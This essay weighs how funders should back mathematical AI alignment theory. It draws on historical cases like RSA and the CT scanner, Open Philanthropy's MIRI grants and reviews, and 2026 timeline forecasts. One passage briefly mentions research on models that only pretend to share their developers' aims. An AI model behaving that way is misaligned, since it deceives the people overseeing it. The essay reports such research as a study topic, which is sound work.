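Patents were less likely to cite mathematics directly than any other field in the study. Mathematics had substantial indirect links to patents, usually through other research. The 20-year figure is therefore more relevant to a funder of mathematics than the six-year one, though even 20 years may be too short because the figure covers all the sciences together.

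The data also leave out the longest delays. The papers date from 1945 to 2013 and the patents from 1976 to 2015, so the longest measurable delay for a paper published in 1990 was 25 years. Inventors may also draw on older textbook mathematics without citing it.

The 80% figure is a poor measure of how much research people use. If every paper had ten citations, three steps forward from one paper could reach as many as 1,000 others, and a patent would need to cite only one of them to be connected to the original. Many citations also only provide background. If each citation had an even chance of showing that one work depended on another, a chain of four would show dependence only about 6% of the time. The last link is especially hard to interpret because patents cite papers mainly to mark the legal limits of an invention.

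*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger, 2024) later used the same measure to examine whether patents closer to science are worth more to the companies that own them. This could help a company choose a research strategy, but it does not estimate the return on a dollar spent on mathematics. Patent value also leaves out most of what a safety funder would care about, since a theorem that prevented an accident might never earn anyone money.

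### From Euler to public-key cryptography

Number theory is the standard example of pure mathematics that became useful. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about the remainders left when one divides large powers by a fixed number, extending a result Pierre de Fermat had stated in 1640. As late as 1940, the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory.

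In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the intended recipient can read it. They did not have a complete system, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one the following year. It is now called RSA, and it works because of Euler's theorem.

A small example uses the prime numbers 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 again and gets back a remainder of 4. Together the two steps raise 4 to the 21st power. Euler's theorem guarantees that the 20th power leaves a remainder of 1, so the 21st leaves 4. The sender needs only the number 33 and the instruction to cube. Finding the recipient's exponent, 7, requires the two primes, and ordinary computers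 have no known fast way to find these when the product has hundreds of digits.

RSA came 214 years after Euler's theorem. It reached ordinary web users in the mid-1990s, through browsers that used it to protect card payments. Most of the 214-year delay had little to do with the mathematics. Nobody in the eighteenth century was exchanging secrets by computer, so more money for number theory would not have brought RSA forward by much.

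Once the right question had been asked, the answer came quickly. Rivest and his colleagues found RSA about a year after Diffie and Hellman's paper. At GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, James Ellis had suggested a similar idea in 1970, and Clifford Cocks, who had trained in number theory, found essentially the same system as RSA in 1973. This is mildly encouraging for alignment theory, where people have already asked the question and the systems for which they need an answer are arriving. However, Cocks could use theorems that mathematicians had built up over centuries, and a well-posed question will not be enough if alignment needs mathematics that nobody has developed.

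### The Radon transform and the CT scanner

The other favourite example is the computed tomography (CT) scanner, which makes an image of a slice through the body from X-rays taken at many angles. The scanner measures the total absorption along each ray and has to calculate the absorption at every point. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that the totals along all lines determine the absorption at every point, and gave a formula for recovering it. The first CT scan of a patient took place in 1971, so the apparent delay was 54 years.

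However, the inventors of the scanner did not use Radon's paper. The physicist Allan Cormack worked out the mathematics himself, published it in 1963 and 1964, and learned of Radon's solution only years later. The engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who built the first clinical scanner, used his own numerical method. Cormack and Hounsfield shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine.

Funding Radon in 1917 would have had little or no effect on when patients first got CT scans, because other people rediscovered his mathematics when they needed it. Early theory helps only if the people who later need it can find it. This is a reason for alignment funders to pay for surveys, workshops and people who explain theory to engineers, as well as for theorems.

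### The missing failures

Both examples became famous because they succeeded, and they would make equally good stories whether one theorem in ten eventually became useful or one in ten thousand. In its call for proposals, NSF similarly claims that its support for mathematics has "reliably produced transformative advances" and mentions cryptography and AI, but it doesn't count the grants that led to nothing useful. This is normal for an agency explaining the value of its work, but it leaves an alignment funder without a success rate to use. Euler's and Radon's results also predate NSF, which was founded in 1950, so the delays before those results were applied don't show how NSF grants perform either.

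Storytellers also prefer surprising examples, and a theorem first applied after two centuries is more surprising than one applied after five years. The famous cases therefore probably overstate the typical delay, while the patent data understate it.

There seems to be no good estimate of the share of mathematics that nobody ever uses outside mathematics. The patent study gives only a hint. A fifth of all cited papers had no link to a patent, and the share was probably higher in mathematics. The study also left out papers with no citations. But some mathematics is useful without a link to a patent. GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret until 1997, so no citation search before then could have found it.

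Funders of mathematics don't need this estimate, because other mathematicians value a good theorem even if it is never applied, and the grant also trains students. An alignment funder would get some of these benefits too. Logical induction, for example, is an interesting result in mathematical logic whether or not it makes AI safer. But a funder who wanted only these benefits could support the best mathematics on any subject, so the benefits are a weak reason to choose alignment theory.

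### A correct theorem can be irrelevant

In an online debate about whether governments should fund alignment research, one participant argued that alignment is almost the opposite of abstract mathematics. Anyone with the right training can check a proof and become confident that it is valid, but it is much harder to check whether the valid mathematics in an alignment paper has anything to do with real AI systems.

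This objection exposes a large gap in the precedent. NSF's review works partly because a number theorist can judge a stranger's work. The same reviewer could tell an alignment funder whether a proof was correct and difficult, but probably not whether its assumptions would hold for an AI system. Mathematical review therefore helps estimate *f*, the chance that researchers find the result, but is of little use for estimating *b*, the chance that the result bears on real systems.

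The earlier example of a model that fails only when two one-in-100,000 conditions hold together shows how large the error can be. One could correctly prove that the model fails on one input in ten billion if the conditions are independent. But if the second condition actually holds half the time when the first does, the model fails on one input in 200,000, which is 50,000 times as often. A reviewer could check every line of the proof without noticing that the conditions aren't independent.

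The best reply in the debate came from a participant who asked whether this means nobody can tell good alignment research from bad. If so, private funders have no advantage over public ones. The participant added that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, but admitted that alignment might be an exception. The first point seems right. The difficulty of judging relevance is a reason to prefer philanthropists to government agencies only if the philanthropists have better judges.

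Strangers can sometimes test relevance as well, provided the system exists and they have access to it. In the example, a tester could find the mistake by running 100 million random inputs. About 1,000 would meet the first condition, and about 500 of those would also meet the second, whereas almost none would if the two conditions were independent. Tests of this kind are possible for ARC's work on current networks, but not yet for a theorem about an idealised agent that nobody can build.

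Cryptography has had the same difficulty. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys from systems such as RSA by measuring how long a computer took to do its calculations. Euler's theorem was still correct, but it doesn't cover how long a calculation takes. Researchers found the gap because they had real machines to attack, and engineers could then change the software. A developer relying on a theorem about a very capable AI system might not get the chance to fix such a gap after discovering it.

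A sensible funder might therefore have mathematicians check the proofs and people who train AI models check the assumptions. Theorists could make the assumptions easier to check by stating which facts about a real system would make their result useless. Reviewers would still disagree about systems that do not exist yet, but their disagreements would be more specific.

### Mathematics with a use in view

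Pure mathematics may be the wrong comparison, because alignment theorists start with a practical problem. Wartime codebreaking and early information theory also started with practical problems, and people used some of their results within months or a few years.

In late 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used the theory of permutations, with help from documents supplied by French intelligence, to work out the internal wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine. Polish codebreakers were soon reading German messages. In 1939 Alan Turing designed a machine in Britain for finding Enigma settings, and the first one was running by March 1940.

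These mathematicians had messages to work on and colleagues waiting for the results. They could also check their solutions easily, since a correct one produced readable German and a wrong one usually produced nonsense. But Rejewski mostly applied existing mathematics, and the delay was many decades if we count from when others first developed the theory of permutations. A funder hoping for similarly fast results in alignment should first ask whether the necessary mathematics exists.

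Information theory is a closer match because much of the theory was new. In 1948 Claude Shannon, working at the telephone company's Bell Labs, proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity, a rate below which suitable codes can make errors as rare as one likes. His proof showed that such codes exist but gave no practical way to use them. Logical induction is similar in that its algorithm exists but is far too slow to run.

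Shannon's theory gave engineers a number they could use immediately. For a common type of channel, the capacity is the bandwidth multiplied by log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power). A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits a second. An engineer whose modem sent 2,400 bits a second would know that the line could, in principle, carry data about twelve times as fast. Agent foundations gives developers no comparable way to calculate how far a real system is from an ideal one.

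A modest practical improvement came two years after Shannon's theory, and something near the ideal took 45 years. In 1950, Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's who was annoyed by a computer that kept stopping when it found errors, published a simple error-correcting code. In 1993, French engineers introduced turbo codes, the first to come close to Shannon's limit with a reasonable amount of computation. Both advances came from a field with a clear use, plenty of customers and a precise target.

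A clear use does not seem to make the science worse. In Ahmadpoor and Jones's data, papers cited directly by patents were four times as likely to be among the most highly cited in their fields. This counts against the idea that a funder has to choose between useful work and important work. It doesn't show that working on practical problems improves research, because a good paper may attract both scientists and inventors.

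Codebreaking and information theory suggest an alternative to NSF's way of funding theory. Rejewski and Turing worked for government codebreaking organisations, and Shannon and Hamming were paid by a company with an enormous telephone network. None of them had to propose a project to get a grant, and all of them could talk to people who had the practical problem. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be a theory group inside an AI company, or an independent institute with good access to the company's models. ARC's agenda would suit such a group better than agent foundations would, for the same reason it suits an ARPA-style director.

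These examples are also successes, so we cannot estimate a success rate from them either. But when mathematics has a clear use, people often notice if it fails. In 1978 Hellman and Ralph Merkle published another public-key system, based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Shamir had broken the basic version by 1982, so anyone relying on it learned within four years that they should stop. If nobody can test an alignment theory on a real system, its errors could go unnoticed for much longer, and its funders might keep paying for it.

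## How philanthropic funders have decided on alignment theory

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much to give MIRI for agent foundations, theoretical work that nobody could test on a real system. Open Philanthropy explained its decision at unusual length because it and other donors had found MIRI's work hard to assess. It renewed its support three times, and MIRI has since written openly about how its research went. No other grant for alignment theory seems to have such a full public record.

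### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what further recruits might add, so it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. Four technical advisers reviewed the papers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, particularly how it might make advanced AI safer.

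The outside reviewers mainly had to judge whether the results were new, well argued and difficult, while the advisers had to judge whether such results would reduce the risk from AI. The answers could be far apart, for example, for a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks a new version of itself before installing it. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot easily prove that it should trust a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar found a partial solution, in which a program can check a chain of successors of any chosen length, with each successor able to check one fewer than the last.

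In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called one of the papers an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The two advisers doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the problem it addressed, and one expected such systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Both advisers also said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit. The outside reviewer could vouch for the mathematics and the advisers could question its relevance, but no single reviewer was well placed to do both.

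Reviewers found most of the other work nontrivial but unimpressive. After consulting its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The comparison is unflattering for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the preference for newer staff may have left out some of its best work.

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy was less sure about the work's relevance than about its progress, because some advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable if pursued well.

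Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but instead gave it $500,000 for one year.

### MIRI's prediction of bad reviews

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, what he expected the reviewers to say. He published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), with a warning that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

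| Subject of the paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect known logical relations between unproved statements | 20% | Unfavourable |
| Probabilities that follow observed patterns, such as those in the digits of pi | 8% | Unfavourable |
| A Bayesian account of approximation algorithms | 25% | Very mixed |
| Software that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Favourable |

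No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation. MIRI (2016) pointed out that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to it. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was compelling alone. He was interested in the conflict between the simplest way to respect logic and the simplest way to learn from patterns, and attempts to reconcile the two had produced logical induction. The professors had therefore judged two steps towards the result without seeing it. Any funder who reviews theory every year or two will sometimes judge work before seeing what it leads to.

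Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected poor reviews whether or not the work was good. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were very weak evidence about the work's quality. Suppose, using invented figures, that strong theory gets a poor review 80% of the time and weak theory 95% of the time. A funder who initially put the chance that the theory was strong at 50% should lower it only to 46% after a poor review, but raise it to 80% after a favourable one. However, any unsuccessful researcher could also say that reviewers would fail to appreciate the work.

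Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had said he expected the ideas that eventually make AI safer to have very simple cores, so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think anyone could have had them. On this view, a complicated proof often means that the researchers are still confused. He may be right, since a good definition often looks obvious afterwards. But a funder who accepts this can't use difficulty as a sign of quality and needs another way to tell good work from bad.

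### Reasons for paying anything

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the $500,000 partly in case its own judgment of the research was wrong. Very few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. If the research was better than it looked, funding it could be very valuable, because ordinary science funders were unlikely to do so.

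Some of Open Philanthropy's other reasons had little to do with the theorems. It thought that MIRI brought new people into AI safety and made the field's thinking more varied. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work, including writing from as far back as 2001 on how to give AI systems the right values, and to compensate senior staff for their time on the review. MIRI had also begun a second research agenda, on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate more highly.

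Besides its worries about the research, the funder thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, and that its staff had too little practical experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount it thought would best signal its attitude, and it did not want others to read the grant as a full endorsement. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to how much the funder valued the research itself.

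In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) estimated a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other approaches that might make the theory unnecessary.

Dewey thought the best case for the theory was that it resembled basic science, where a feeling that something fundamental was missing had led to the work of Maxwell, Einstein and Turing. Like the stories about useful theorems, this argument leaves out the people who felt the same and found nothing. Dewey looked for closer precedents but found no case where someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or avoid a fault in it. Soares replied that early design choices can cause trouble for decades. His example was the decision in the early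 1970s about how the C programming language should mark the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

Few AI researchers had taken up the theory, and Dewey also counted this against it. But he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it, which he attributed to social barriers and poor communication. He thought the same explanation was less likely for AI researchers, because they had shown more interest in other problems MIRI had raised and the advisers had understood the work well.

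Dewey's 10% applies only if the theory reaches maturity, so it is mostly an estimate of *b*, the chance that a result bears on real systems. If the chances of finding the results and of finding them in time were each 0.3, the invented value used earlier, the overall chance of success would be 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.9%. A funder might still pay for that if success were important enough. Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out if he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and he was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

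### The renewals

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was close to the sum it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly.

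Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, after considering its advisers' views. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable." One enthusiastic expert could reasonably support that conclusion, and ARPA-E's directors treated proposals with a single very high score in a similar way. How much one favourable review should count depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked, which it did not report. On the invented figures above, a dozen reviews of weak theory would include at least one favourable review 46% of the time.

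Praise for the result did little to show that developers would ever use it, which had been the advisers' main doubt.

Open Philanthropy changed its process for the next two grants by having a committee set the amounts. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the first grant was $2.65 million over two years, and the funder saw the basic arguments for and against much as before. Open Philanthropy lists the second, made in 2020, as $7.7 million and states no term. The four grants totaled about $14.6 million.

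Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how a committee of staff and trusted outsiders divided a fixed budget among several organisations. Members read material from the organisations, discussed it, and each voted on how to split the money. The funder averaged the votes to leave room for individual judgment. If one of five members wanted to give an organisation $10 million and the other four wanted to give it nothing, it would receive $2 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing.

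Open Philanthropy argued in an early post that when NIH averages reviewers' scores, it favours safe biology that many people find worthwhile over bolder work that some love and others dismiss. A divisive proposal with a low average score falls below the funding line and gets nothing. Averaging amounts of money avoids this problem, because a divisive organisation still gets a share of what its supporters would give.

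Open Philanthropy created the committee because, by its own account, its grantees had grown and it was not giving them enough oversight for how much of their funding it provided. It also warned that other donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. It closed the committee in February 2022 and passed the work to two staff teams.

### What became of the research

By the time of the 2017 renewal, MIRI had started to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017). In the new research, MIRI was looking for a way to build advanced AI systems that people could understand and align more easily than those trained by deep learning. It kept most of this research private.

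MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed." Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly. Its leaders thought that alignment research had a deadline, and that they should switch to something with a real chance of affecting the first very capable systems.

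MIRI's spending grew from $1.65 million in 2015 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. It reported about $6.4 million of support for 2020, of which $4.38 million, or roughly two-thirds, came from Open Philanthropy.

Some agent foundations work continued. MIRI highlighted Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames," a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism," a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Kosoy's draft on approximation algorithms, which had received mixed reviews in 2016, appeared in a journal in 2020. She later received money from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, so at least one other funder has seen promise in this line of research.

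In 2023 MIRI changed its priorities more fundamentally. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and explain its views to a wider public. It still planned to invest in research, but expected policy and communications to matter more.

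### Whether the doubts or the grants were right

In 2020, MIRI announced that its 2017 project had failed and that it was giving the project up. Open Philanthropy's advisers had reviewed different research, agent foundations, so the announcement doesn't directly test their judgment, although MIRI's complaint about slow progress resembles their worry about timing.

Later events support the advisers more strongly. Deep learning has produced every leading AI system of the past ten years, and there is no sign that developers use agent foundations to make these systems safer. The advisers' prediction runs to 2036, so it could still turn out to be wrong.

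That does not make the first grant a mistake. A bet with a small chance of a large benefit usually fails, so one failure is weak evidence that the bet was bad. Suppose an observer in 2016 considered two views equally likely, one giving MIRI a 10% chance of producing something extremely valuable and the other 1%. After MIRI failed, the observer should lower the probability of the more hopeful view only from 50% to about 48%. The $500,000 grant also let the funder look closely at an unusual approach, and the funder gave good reasons for wanting to do so.

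The later grants are harder to defend from the public record. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that further support in two or three years would probably depend on a stronger case for the research. By 2019 its view of the arguments had changed little, but its grants kept growing, and it made the largest in the same year that MIRI gave up on its main project. The committee may have learned things in private that justified the money. But MIRI kept most of its research confidential by default, so outsiders could not check it as they could check the published papers in 2016.

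There is more evidence to support Open Philanthropy's hope of bringing people into the field. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, surveyed the main proposals for building safe AI with methods like today's and mentored two newcomers. One of them, Mark Xu, wrote about whether training could produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed experiments on such pretence among its favourite topics. Neither man's work belongs to agent foundations, and both might have done similar work elsewhere, but an institute can be useful to a field even if its main research programme fails.

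A full judgment should also consider what else the money could have funded. The obvious alternative is more practical alignment research, which Dewey preferred. But *What just happened?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that researchers in this "pragmatic" tradition played a major role in making AI more capable, and so helped the leading companies move faster towards the systems these researchers worried about. If so, some of this practical research may have done harm as well as good, and a grant for theory that achieved little could compare better than it first appears. The essay's claim is hard to test, because the companies had strong reasons to improve their models anyway.

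On the evidence so far, the doubts about agent foundations were right, but the first grant was still reasonable. The outcome doesn't show that the later increases were justified, or that they were foolish.

### A funder who deferred to PIBBSS

Open Philanthropy spent months on a decision it still felt unsure about. A smaller funder can give its money to an organisation with better judgment and let that organisation decide how to spend it. Ryan Kidd did this in 2024 as a Manifund regrantor, giving $25,000 to PIBBSS. PIBBSS helps experienced academics from outside computer science move into AI safety. Kidd helps run MATS, a larger training programme for safety researchers.

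In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) argued that speculative basic research had a low chance of success but could be critical if more practical methods failed. Large funders had moved towards applied work and away from agent foundations. He did not really know how to evaluate such research, so he preferred to rely on PIBBSS's expertise. He gave the smallest amount the project would accept, partly to leave time for other donors to consider it. He did not think his money would make much difference to an organisation that already had a large budget.

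This is an honest way to deal with ignorance, but it still requires someone's judgment. Kidd had to decide whose judgment to trust, and he relied mainly on PIBBSS's past recruits and on his respect for people who had run it. He had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants, and he urged it to publish its methods and ask for criticism. A selection committee there considered the fellowship applicants, and mentors made the final choice. So the donor depended on several people to choose the theorist, each relying partly on the next.

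Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS would retreat from strange ideas towards mainstream work on the insides of neural networks. Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS before she joined Safeguarded AI, replied that she had not been entirely happy with the research from its first two years. She had seen many attractive theories fail to produce anything useful because no evidence could correct them. She still favoured ambitious theory, but wanted theorists to look for predictions they could test. She thought PIBBSS was best placed to support ideas at their earliest stage, until they had some evidence that could persuade other funders.

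Another participant, Adam Scholl, asked whether a programme that valued quick feedback would have accepted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, thought it would, and doubted that Carnot and Shannon had worked without help from the technology of their time. Shannon's career partly supports Teixeira, since Shannon worked for a telephone company, but it also supports Scholl, since Shannon's theorem did not depend on any quick experiment. A funder could reasonably ask a theorist to keep in contact with people who train AI models without requiring experimental results every few months.

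### What an individual theorist can expect

A theorist outside an institute usually gets a much smaller and shorter grant than MIRI did. The average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was about $43,000, which would last six months for a researcher who needs $86,000 a year. That average covers all the fund's subjects, and nobody seems to have published a separate one for theorists. Typical grants from the fund's successor would last the same researcher from about six weeks to nearly two years.

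Training programmes are short. According to Kidd, MATS lasts ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, but people who can connect new theory to experiments ideally need a programme of 12 to 24 months. He added that such people often take years to develop and that few employers advertise for them.

On Manso's account, short grants are a poor way to encourage exploration if renewal depends on early success. Alignment funders seldom set formal milestones, so a theorist may have considerable freedom during the grant. But a theorist with a six-month grant will soon have to apply again, and an incomplete proof is hard to present in an application.

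### Theory in the 2025 call and in 2026

Open Philanthropy made its largest public invitation to alignment researchers, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), shortly before changing its name. It offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, marked eight of them as favourites, and warned that proposals in three others would face a high bar.

One of the favourites, estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to find by random testing, was close to ARC's agenda. Theory about why models generalise well or badly was listed, but not as a favourite. The high bar applied to conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and to entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Agent foundations had no area of its own, so a theorist would probably have had to apply under one of those two headings or outside the list.

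Open Philanthropy still saw a need for theory. In the same call, it explained that existing safety techniques may fail for AI far beyond human ability, and that fixing this seems to require fundamental research. It also acknowledged that the list favours subjects its grant evaluators know well. A high bar for new theory may therefore reflect the funder's difficulty in judging such work as much as any belief that it is less valuable.

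The terms suited defined projects better than open-ended ones. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would usually last six months to two years. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a final decision within roughly two months. The funder would also give existing institutes money not tied to a project, and could pay to start new institutes, though the new ones would face more checks and a higher standard.

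In 2026 Coefficient Giving put much larger sums into mathematical and other rigorous alignment research, mostly through new organisations. Its grant to Resolution alone could be about eleven times as large as the four MIRI grants together. The new grants give the leaders of each institute more say over what to research, but they do not reverse the 2016 judgment, because the new organisations may not plan to work on agent foundations.

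The funder also decides faster than it did in 2016, when it took twelve reviewers, 100 hours of a programme officer's time and a day-long meeting to settle on $500,000. The longer process didn't resolve the question of relevance, so a shorter one may lose less than it seems to. But a quick private decision leaves outsiders much less to examine than the 2016 reviews and MIRI's replies, which people could dispute at the time and can still use to check the funder's reasoning ten years later.

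### Comparison with HHMI, DARPA and NSF mathematics

Alignment funders have borrowed from each of the older models. They often let the people they support choose their own problems, as HHMI does, and they let a few well-informed people make decisions without having to follow a panel, as DARPA does. The largest difference is that HHMI investigators and university mathematicians usually still have a salary after they lose their support. None of the philanthropic arrangements here guarantees one, so theorists take more of the risk.

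| Funder | What it funds | For how long | Who judges | How it treats failure | How support ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI | A chosen scientist | Seven years, renewable | A panel of eminent outside scientists | Tolerates early failure and looks for a few excellent results later | Two more years of salary and laboratory money after a failed review |
| DARPA | Teams within a programme | Usually a few years, with managers who serve three to five | The programme manager | Lets the manager change or stop a project | When the project finishes or the manager stops it |
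| NSF mathematics | A project that the researcher proposes | Up to five years | Usually three or more outside experts, who advise NSF staff | Rarely intervenes, but a weak record may hurt the next application | When the grant runs out, though the university salary usually continues |
| Open Philanthropy, for MIRI | A whole institute | One to three years at a time, where it stated a term | Staff and advisers at first, then a committee | Renewed support despite continuing doubts | When the grant runs out, with no promise of renewal |
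| Manifund regrantor, for PIBBSS | An organisation that selects researchers | One payment | One regrantor, who relied on PIBBSS's expertise | Sets no formal test | When the organisation has spent the money |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | Mostly defined projects, and some institutes | Usually six months to two years for a project | Grant staff, in areas chosen with technical advisers | Sets no general rule in advance | When the grant runs out, unless the researcher wins another |

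## What short AI timelines do to the value of slow research

None of the older funders had to ask whether a result would arrive before a particular date. Such a funder usually loses some benefit with each year of delay but keeps the rest. Even in wartime codebreaking, the loss from a late solution grew gradually as messages went unread. Alignment theory might lose most of its value at once if developers build a very capable system before the theory is ready to help them, and then cannot correct that system.

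How much this should worry a funder depends on when the deadline falls. Forecasts published in 2026 for roughly comparable milestones range from 2027 to 2050.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The shortest detailed timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 and forecasts several milestones separately. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group treats this as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

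In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened only slightly, and that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

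The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and successful forecasters about AI. The survey behind *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) ran from 20 April to 11 May. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

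| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
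| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

Lee also discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, which contains nine predictions for the coming year. The last is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether it came true.

The November change came mostly from one report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that the use of AI in research explained about 80% of the acceleration. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the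 real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgment.

Three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. Their forecasts have also moved in both directions before. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's median forecast for AGI as 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. A funder who planned a ten-year theory programme around 2035 would have had to reconsider within a year.

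The late dates have problems too. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitics, had underestimated AI more than the experts. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give 2050 less weight, but 18 months of faster progress than expected does not show that the last and hardest parts of human work will also be automated sooner than expected. The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding.

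### An AGI date is not the deadline

Alignment theory may be needed well before AGI arrives, because developers settle much of a system's design before they start training it. A theorem published afterwards can influence only later adjustments or the next system. Anthropic now plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A theory meant to shape pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, would have to be ready early enough for engineers to understand and test it before then.

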